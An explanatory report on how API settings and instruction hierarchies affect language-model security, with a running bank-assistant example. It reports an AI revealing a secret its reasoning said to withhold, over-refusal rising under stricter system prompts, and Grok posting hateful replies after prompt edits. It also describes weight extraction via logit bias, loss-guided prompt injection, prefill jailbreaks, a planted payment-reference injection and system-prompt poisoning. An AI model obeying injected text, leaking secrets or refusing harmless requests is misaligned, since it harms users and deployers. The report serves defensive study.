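Two teams independently found that these settings, used together, could expose part of a commercial model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same weakness to estimate the size of a third.

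Each logit is the product of the final hidden state h, which Safety Anchor holds in place, and a fixed list of numbers for that token. Stacking the fixed lists as rows gives the final layer's matrix W, so the logits are

z = Wh

The length of h is the hidden size, d, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models (2023), for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. The logits therefore can't all vary independently.

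A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2 shows the consequence:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose an outsider can see the logits but not W or h. In every row, the logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because its hidden state has only two numbers to vary. The matrix of logits has two independent columns, so its rank is 2, which is the hidden size. In general, if Q holds the logits for n prompts and H holds their hidden states, then

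Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ d

With enough prompts, the rank normally reaches d and stops rising.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Both teams therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

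The same calculation recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible d × d matrix G. G can't be determined from the outputs because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh, so a model with final layer WG and hidden state G⁻¹h would produce the same logits.

OpenAI's service didn't return full sets of logits, only the log-probabilities of the top five tokens. But a large bias could lift any chosen token into the top five, so an outsider could piece together the full set from many requests. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

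| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650 in nearly 6,000 outputs, but estimated the size at 4,096 because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the count. The estimate is reasonable, but it depends partly on that convention.

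Carlini and colleagues showed that two ordinary settings could together reveal weights that the provider meant to keep secret. These weights came from the final layer, a small part of the model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for them and no obvious way to extract deeper layers.

### What developers lost

After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped token bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, though bias still influenced which token the model chose. Users in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to 3 March. One user had been setting the bias of certain tokens to 100 so that the top probabilities would include only those tokens, and asked for another way to do it.

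Google also changed its interface. These changes made extraction more expensive but did not rule it out, since Carlini and colleagues showed that slower methods could work with token bias alone. Removing token bias would have stopped every method that Finlayson and colleagues knew of, but developers use it to block unwanted words and control the output. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of those uses.

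Many reasoning models support neither setting. Microsoft listed token bias, log-probabilities and temperature, which controls randomness, as unsupported on the reasoning models it offered in 2025. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes losing a confidence score for answers after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another reports that those models returned log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, unless the developer also required a fixed output format. OpenAI says only that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so these later restrictions may have had nothing to do with security.

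Withholding probabilities also makes it harder for customers to check on a provider. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the set of logits a model can produce works as a signature. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but still fit the old signature, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If they no longer fit, the final layer has changed. The bank could use this test to detect changes its provider had made since the bank last tested its assistant.

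Settings that control randomness can affect safeguards too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that if a developer changes these settings, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's watermark. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject requests that use them.

### Training loss as a signal to attackers

Fine-tuning services report the loss during training so customers can see whether the job is going well. The loss depends on how probable the model finds the target reply, so it reveals much the same information as returned log-probabilities. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the reported loss to improve prompt injections against Google's Gemini models.

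The attacker uses the fine-tuning loss to score different wordings of a prompt injection and has no use for the fine-tuned model itself. A lower loss means that the wording makes the attacker's chosen reply more likely, so an automated search can keep the best wording and try to improve it. The attack puts users of the original model at risk, such as anyone who asks an assistant to summarise a web page containing the finished injection. Screening jobs for harmful training data offers little protection, because Labunets and colleagues report that the provider can't distinguish these jobs from harmless ones.

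They tested 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a public security benchmark from Meta. The table shows the average attack success rates:

| Version of the injection | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by training loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The random search is the fairer comparison because it also had many attempts at each injection. Using the loss raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points over random search on each model. Injections that tried to send users to a fake password page succeeded in only about 10% to 20% of cases. Each search needed 90 fine-tuning requests and took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro or 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All the attacks together cost less than $10 because Google did not charge for fine-tuning these models.

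The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the learning rate and required at least four examples in each batch, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. These limits also gave honest customers less control over training. A customer with only ten examples, for instance, would now get three weight updates per pass instead of as many as ten. A customer with thousands of examples might hardly notice. Labunets and colleagues attacked only Google's service, but found that some other providers' settings did not rule out the same method.

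### Replies begun by the developer

Anthropic used to offer a feature called prefill, which let developers write the first words of Claude's reply and had the model continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting output in a format such as JSON, skipping introductory remarks and keeping the model in character during role-play. For example, a developer who wanted JSON could supply the opening bracket, and the model would normally continue with the data.

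Prefill lets a developer write the start of the model's reply. This can weaken refusals, which depend heavily on the opening tokens. If the reply already begins by agreeing, the model has passed the point where it would usually refuse. Kazdan and colleagues found that even an untuned Llama model usually gave harmful replies once they forced a different opening.

Anthropic has since removed prefill from its newer models. The software company Agno dates the change to Claude 4.6 in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that a prefilled request returns an error and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Unlike prefill, an instruction doesn't force the model to begin its response a certain way, so the model can still refuse.

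Honest developers could no longer guarantee that a reply would begin as they specified. Agno reports that requests ending in a prefilled reply failed silently or came out malformed until it changed its software. Another developer, ProAndMax, wrote a tool that turns old prefills into instructions, and complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had given no notice period. Anthropic's October notice for Claude Haiku 5.5 lists prefill among the features that may stop working but gives no reason, so protecting refusals may not have been the aim. The change also doesn't protect open models, because anyone who runs one controls the whole token sequence and can begin the reply however they like.

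Developers can also change earlier parts of a conversation, because their software often resends the whole history with each request. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, limits this. According to Anthropic, the service rejects a request if the developer has edited the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. Developers who routinely edit old messages, perhaps to shorten them, may have to rewrite their code.

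### Forced output formats

A developer can require a reply to follow a fixed structure, such as a JSON object with certain fields, so that other software can read it. Usually, the system does this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. This amounts to a strong negative token bias that changes as the reply grows. Anthropic says its version, structured outputs, reduces retries and removes the need for complex error handling.

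A strict output format can also interfere with refusals. If the reply must start with a bracket and a field name, the model can't start with its usual refusal. It might still decline inside a text field, but not if every field accepts only a number or a choice from a fixed list. This risk follows from how the method works, but the experiments on opening tokens don't measure how often it leads to harmful replies.

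Honest uses can go wrong in the same way. If the bank's assistant must label every payment "genuine" or "fraudulent", it has to pick one even when the evidence is unclear. The bank could add a third label, "refer to staff", so that the model can decline to choose and still produce output the bank's software can read.

Forced tool use, a related setting, makes the model call a tool instead of replying in text. Anthropic dropped it with Claude Fable 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't support it either. Developers can still require that any tool request has the right format. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic advises them to explain in the prompt when the tool applies. An application that needs a tool call at every step must therefore check that the model made one and handle any text replies.

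## How layered system prompts are ranked, and where the ranking fails

In one conversation, the bank's assistant can receive conflicting instructions from the provider, the bank, the customer and a stranger whose text arrives through the account plugin. The model should resolve these conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources by whose instructions prevail. The usual order, from highest priority to lowest, is provider, bank, customer, then tool output. Some models have learned this order much better than others.

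### Role markers and attention

Each message in the token sequence carries a role marker. Well-built software converts whatever a customer types into ordinary tokens, so a customer can't create a marker by typing its text. The markers are therefore fairly reliable evidence of who wrote each message, but they don't restrict what the model does with the text.

This is because of how models combine tokens. Components called attention heads gather information from all the tokens so far. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the output of one head as

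o = Σₜ αₜvₜ

where vₜ is a list of numbers calculated from token t, and αₜ is the share of attention that the token gets. The sum covers the provider's rules, the bank's rules, the customer's question and the stranger's payment reference alike. An operating system can refuse to open a file for someone without permission, but nothing in this sum checks permissions. A head gives the system prompt more weight only if training has led it to. In one failure that Zeng and colleagues examined, attention was concentrated on the user's conflicting instruction, especially in the later layers.

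Some models have not learned the ranking at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight.

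### Who may override what

OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it:

| Level | Who can change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, through any message |
| System | OpenAI, through its own system messages |
| Developer | The deployer |
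| User | The deployer or the user |
| Guideline | The deployer or the user, even by implication |

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, neither a user nor a deployer can override the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb. But the policy against abuse has lower authority than a user's request, so the model should generally comply when users ask it to make fun of them. Tool output has no authority of its own. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values and changing some defaults, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A deployer that relies on a particular default should therefore check the current version.

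Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic sets the outer limits, deployers can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can make further changes if the deployer allows it. A few "hard constraints" apply whatever anyone asks, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). For most other decisions, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and have the model use judgement. It acknowledges that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. In unusual cases, relying on judgement makes it harder for deployers to predict what they can change.

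### A conflict at the bank

Suppose the bank's system prompt requires replies in English, because the staff who review conversations read only English. It also gives one phone number for reporting fraud. A customer asks for a summary in French of last week's payments. The plugin returns the payments. One is a penny from a stranger, and its payment reference contains an instruction for the assistant to give out a different fraud number.

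Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, define the instructions that a model should follow as

A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I ranks above i and conflicts with i}

I is the set of all instructions in the conversation, and A is what remains after removing every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. The request for French conflicts with the bank's language rule, and the stranger's instruction conflicts with the bank's fraud number, so A excludes both. The assistant should therefore summarise the payments in English and, if the customer asks about fraud, give the bank's number. If the bank had not specified a language, the customer would have got a reply in French.

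The assistant may still mention the stranger's reference as part of the payment record. Kariyappa and Suh show that whether text is an instruction or just information can depend on the rest of the conversation. In their example, an email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is just something to report. If the user wants the assistant to answer new emails, the question becomes a request for information, which may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details. A filter applied only to the email couldn't distinguish the two cases.

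### How developers train the ranking

Most of the training builds on *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace and colleagues used invented conflicts to train models to put higher-priority instructions first. To build such a dataset, someone has to decide which instructions should prevail in each example. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, automate this step. Their system splits a conversation into single instructions and gives each an authority number A: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools, documents and earlier conversation. A classifier finds the pairs that contradict each other. A solver then chooses which instructions to keep by maximising

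Σ wᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ = B^(K − Aᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps instruction i and 0 if it drops it, and the solver can't keep two instructions that contradict each other. K is the depth of the hierarchy and B is a large number. With K = 2 and B = 100, a system instruction has a weight of 10,000, a user instruction 100 and a tool instruction 1. One rule from the bank would outweigh 99 contradictory requests from the customer. The researchers train the model to prefer replies that follow the solver's choice over those that follow a dropped instruction. They report significant improvements when instructions conflict, but the method depends on the classifier finding the contradictions, and it doesn't cover conflicts between instructions of equal rank.

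**Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards** doesn't need example answers. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built 7,192 training examples with rules that a program can check, and had a Claude model rewrite half the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asks for a five-step meal plan without special formatting. The model reasons about the conflict before answering, and a program rewards it if the answer has at least eight highlighted sections.

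The researchers tested the trained models on IHEval, a benchmark from early 2025 that ranks system prompts above users, users above conversation history, and history above tool output. It had shown that models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and that stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. These are the scores on its conflict tasks:

| Model | Reasoning only | With a reminder of the ranking | After training, with the reminder |
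|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

The 2026 model, Qwen3.6, gained almost 20 points from the reminder alone, so the early finding about reminders no longer holds for every model. The smaller models needed the training. Training Qwen3-8B with random rewards instead did not improve its score, which suggests that the checks themselves mattered. The training data contained nothing about safety, yet Qwen3-8B also became better at resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection when the system prompt included safety rules. Phi-4-mini, however, became more vulnerable on one prompt injection test.

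**Source embeddings** change the model's input. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Instructional Segment Embedding, a method that Zeng and colleagues describe, adds a second learned list that depends on whether the token came from the system prompt, the user or other data. Every token then carries a label of its source, not just the marker at the start of the message, but the model still has to learn how to use that label.

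**Steering** needs no further training. Zeng and colleagues look for attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the next token than the conflicting system instruction does. They then multiply the values in those heads:

o = Σₜ αₜ(mₜvₜ)

The multiplier mₜ is above 1 for tokens in the system instruction, below 1 for tokens in the user's conflicting instruction and 1 for the rest. In one set of simple conflicts, applying the multiplier raised Llama-3.1-70B's compliance with the system prompt from 4.9% to 92.0%. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that stressed the rule raised compliance only to 31.7%.

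Steering requires someone to identify the two conflicting passages first, and it can favour whichever one they choose. In another test, the researchers used it to make a model favour an intern's instruction over a chief executive's. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so the bank couldn't add it to a model it uses through a provider's service.

### IH-Benchmark

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by three researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, running each test five times. In 499 of the conflicts, a user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In the other 1,824, a tool returns text containing an instruction that interferes with the user's task. Some of these scenarios use simulated coding, retail and health support agents that choose their own tool calls, whereas IHEval supplied the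 calls and results in advance.

A model passes a test if it follows the higher-ranking requirement. On average, the models passed 84.6% of tests with a conflict between system and user, and 69.6% of those with a conflict between user and tool. They passed more than 96% of similar tests without a conflict, so most failures were not due to the tasks themselves.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
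|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A deployer that tested only whether users could override its system prompt would find Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 similar, and would miss the large difference between them when an assistant reads text written by strangers.

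Resistance also depended on what the injected instruction asked for. On average, models resisted closing other people's support tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted changing the language of the reply only 45.9% of the time and misreporting the tool's information only 45.4%. The last figure is worrying for a bank whose customers rely on the assistant for correct details. McCauley and colleagues can't rule out that models resist some actions because their safety training covers them. If so, the better scores are partly due to models recognising suspicious requests, and models would be less likely to resist an instruction that looks harmless.

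Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. A detailed warning about tool output raised the average pass rate from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20's rate rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Nova 2 Lite's, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. The bank would have to test a warning on its own model before relying on it.

When the models passed, they generally still did the user's task rather than refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 passes on tool conflicts, 79% of replies fully completed the task and another 17% substantially completed it. But the injected instructions came from fixed templates, and each test had only one user message. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score is therefore strong evidence that it resists those templates, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who keeps adapting. The newest models in the table date from early 2026,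 so the scores may understate what current models can do.

### Explicit privilege tags

Roles are too coarse to rank instructions in some products. A coding agent might read instructions from a company, a team and a skill's author, all under the same role. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software wrap each instruction in a tag with a privilege number. A rule at the start of the prompt tells the model to follow the instruction with the lower number when two conflict.

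One study tested 13 models on 853 tasks with instructions at up to 12 levels of privilege. Each of the 427 coding tasks included 12 style instructions, such as how to indent code or name variables, with an average of 9.8 conflicting pairs per task. The other 426 tasks came from 46 real agents, with conflicting instructions added. To pass, a model had to follow every instruction that should prevail and, on coding tasks, write code that worked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

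These scores look much worse than those on IH-Benchmark partly because a model must follow every prevailing instruction to be marked correct. If a model handled each of six prevailing style instructions correctly 87% of the time, independently, it would get all six right only 0.87⁶ ≈ 43% of the time. Errors in the tasks also limit the highest attainable score, which the researchers estimate at around 80% or above. But adding levels and conflicts lowered accuracy even when the number of prevailing instructions stayed the same. Going from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts reduced accuracy by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

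GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. The researchers also tested a version of the tags in which a higher number meant more privilege, and changed the numbers by up to three without changing their order. This should not have affected the outcome, but 16.4% of GPT-5.4's results switched between pass and fail.

Tags also give attackers something new to forge. Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that a trusted party assigns the tags, and they didn't test attackers who write their own. A deployer using this method would have to remove or neutralise any tags in customers' messages and tool output before passing that text to the model.

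### Why reasoning models still fail

A model that reasons before answering leaves a written trace, which can help explain a failure. Kariyappa and Suh used these traces to sort failures into three kinds:

- **Identification:** the model overlooks or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** it finds the instructions but ranks them wrongly.
- **Realisation:** it reaches the right decision in its reasoning, then writes a reply that breaks it.

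The researchers tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on IHEval conflicts, inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the user's conflicting request. The models generally failed more often in longer conversations. On formatting and wording rules, Qwen3.6 mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together, but increasingly overlooked the system instruction as the conversation grew. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last stage. The researchers also describe a model that noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its answer. A reasoning trace may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, so these categories describe what the model wrote and not necessarily why it failed.

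One of their tests closely resembles the bank's language conflict. The system prompt required English, and the user eventually asked for French. Gemma-4-31B kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. But when the researchers asked it only whether the latest request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

They built two monitors that use this ability. The input monitor runs alongside the main reply and restarts it with a warning if it finds a conflict. The output monitor checks the draft reply and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The output monitor cut failures on formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% across three models, but raised median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

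Attackers who adapted to the model's replies succeeded more often. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor cut their success by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had detected the conflict in nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so the remaining problem was mostly getting the model to act on the warning.

### What a stricter system prompt changes

Deployers often try to make an assistant safer by adding stricter wording to its system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, November 2026) suggests that this mainly makes the model refuse more, whether or not a request is harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, which had different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each kind had a vague version,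 an explicit version and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases.

The researchers separated two effects with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

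The average c was 0.553 for prompts that prioritised answering and 0.302 for prompts that prioritised refusal. If d′ stays at 2.36, a typical value in the study, this drop in c raises refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and of harmless requests from about 4% to 7%. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts. Making the prompts more explicit also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, but had no statistically significant effect on d′.

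The kind of prompt also had some effect on d′, but a much smaller and less consistent one than the choice of model. A bank that wants its assistant to recognise fraud attempts without turning away fraud victims may therefore gain more from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt.

The evidence is weaker for the newest models because the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. A small language model classified the replies, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on 68.6% of a sample of 105. The test prompts also set one priority at a time, while real system prompts usually combine many.

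### Better training or outside enforcement

The case for relying on training is that the best models have improved quickly and many rules can't be enforced any other way. An ordinary permission system can't judge whether a reply stays on topic, treats a competitor fairly or reports a document accurately. The best models on IH-Benchmark followed these rules in nearly all the tests.

The case for enforcing rules outside the model is that attackers can retry, so even a small failure rate is a problem. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better training can lower the failure rate, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow the rules when a prompt uses untested wording. Some results changed with irrelevant privilege numbers, and models lost track of rules in long conversations, as one would expect if following the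 ranking is a learned habit.

The better choice depends on whether a program can check the rule. On IH-Benchmark, models obeyed a system prompt banning all tool calls only 53.2% of the time on average. A deployer can get close to 100% by not connecting the tools. Similarly, the bank's account plugin should take the customer's identity from the login, never from the model, so that no wording can open another customer's account. McCauley and colleagues note that a system can also give an authenticated permission checker authority over the model, whereas a document that merely claims to contain a permission has no such authority.

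Enforcing rules in software outside the model also leaves a gap. If a customer is allowed to book appointments, the software will accept a booking even when the assistant is following instructions that a stranger wrote in a payment reference. The bank can require the customer to confirm each booking, but not every sentence the assistant writes. An otherwise normal reply can give a false phone number for reporting fraud without breaking any access rule. Software could check phone numbers against an approved list, but the bank still depends on the model's training to prevent false statements that no program can recognise.

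## Unauthorised changes to a system prompt

A model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will also follow a system prompt that someone has tampered with. If a thief changes the fraud hotline number in a bank's system prompt, the assistant will give the thief's number to every customer who asks for the hotline, and training the assistant to follow the hierarchy better will only make it do so more reliably.

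Deployers normally use the same system prompt for every conversation, so one edit changes the input to all of them and stays in effect until someone reverses it. A prompt injection affects only the conversations in which the model reads the injected text. In August 2026, users of the social network X put offensive claims about Elon Musk in their profiles and got Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to post them. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, they did this by asking Grok to repeat the profile text, so the injection affected only replies that drew on those profiles.

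An edit can also remove a safeguard. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists system prompts, safety training and filters among the company's protections against misuse. The prompts tell xAI's models to refuse harmful requests and not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit the prompts can weaken those protections without changing the weights or the filters.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

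In February 2025, soon after the release of Grok 3, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. A user found the instruction by asking Grok a question about disinformation and having it print the rules it followed. xAI reversed the edit once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". That assessment is generous, since xAI's code reviewers had missed the change, according to the technology site eWeek.

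The second edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed the Grok bot that replies to posts on X to give a particular response on a political topic. For several hours, the bot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and users again noticed before the company did. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of those questions, including one about a baseball player's salary and one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

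xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, called the edit unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not explain how anyone had got past the existing review, as Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out.

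The May edit may have affected other subjects too. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this as a possible cause, though xAI had not confirmed a link.

According to xAI, a software update caused Grok's offensive posts in July, not an unauthorised edit. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software that fed the bot brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

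Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Engineers removed parts of the instructions, compared the results and traced the behaviour to three lines. These were instructions to be blunt and not fear offending people, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

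None of the three lines is an instruction to produce hate speech, and a reviewer might reasonably have approved each of them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that models don't precisely understand their system prompts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If he is right, reading a prompt carefully can't replace testing it.

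### Whether xAI kept its promises

Within two months of xAI's promise to publish its prompts, the software developer Simon Willison searched their published history for the line about not fearing to offend people and didn't find it. xAI had been publishing the prompts by hand, and Willison urged it to update the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, was published in July 2026 and dates the last update to xAI's public prompts to December 2025. The Grok prompts on GitHub had therefore probably fallen behind the product, although a prompt could in principle go seven months without an edit. Anthropic updated its published prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a similar period. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted one update as of November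 2025, and the 2026 index counts three.

The monitoring team xAI had promised didn't prevent a long incident in July. xAI says it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the incident lasted 16 hours from the update, which puts its end at about three that afternoon. It is harder to judge whether xAI tightened its reviews, because internal approvals leave no public record. If the July fault came in through other code, as xAI says, it wouldn't have tested those reviews anyway.

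### Experiments with poisoned prompts

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) study what an attacker could do with control of the system prompt and describe six ways to gain that control. In three, the attacker breaks into an existing product by exploiting a flaw in the application, exploiting a flaw in a software library it uses, or intercepting traffic between the application and the model. In the other three, the victim installs an application, library or shared service that the attacker prepared in advance. The list omits insiders, such as the person who made the February edit to Grok's system prompt.

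They define poisoning formally. If s is the original prompt, s′ the altered one and f(s, x) the model's reply to a user's message x, then s′ is poisoned if there is a non-empty set of messages X such that

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X

This is too broad to separate an attack from an improvement, since a helpful edit also changes replies. It is still a useful measure of reach, because a larger X means the edit changes replies to more of what users ask.

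The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on five tasks: rating the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam, finding security flaws in code, judging logical arguments and comparing decimal numbers.

| What the attacker adds | Where it worked | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A direct order, such as to lower every score | All five tasks and all models | Very little |
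| Worked examples with wrong answers | Emotion, spam and decimals | Mainly affects messages similar to the examples |
| Worked examples with right answers but faulty reasoning | Code, logic and decimals | Weaker on large reasoning models and weakest on the small one |

The first result is what a working instruction hierarchy should produce, since the model is obeying its system prompt. The faulty reasoning is harder for a reviewer to detect. An example might compare 9.7 with 9.8 by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. That gives the right answer, so the example looks correct, but the same method makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. Large reasoning models sometimes noticed the inconsistency and hesitated. DeepSeek-V3 got the decimals right when a user's message set out the correct steps in detail, but hints about what to look for didn't fix the search for security flaws.

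Wrong examples did more damage in long conversations, where the model's earlier answers influenced later ones. Guo and Cai rate each attack as highly effective, partly effective or ineffective but don't give success rates, and the models they tested are now old. The results show that these edits can work, but not how often they would succeed against a current product.

### Memory and saved instructions

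In some products, users can save standing instructions, and the assistant may also save notes about them as they talk. Software adds this text to each new conversation with that user. Tampering with it affects only that user, but the change carries over to new conversations, as an edit to the system prompt would.

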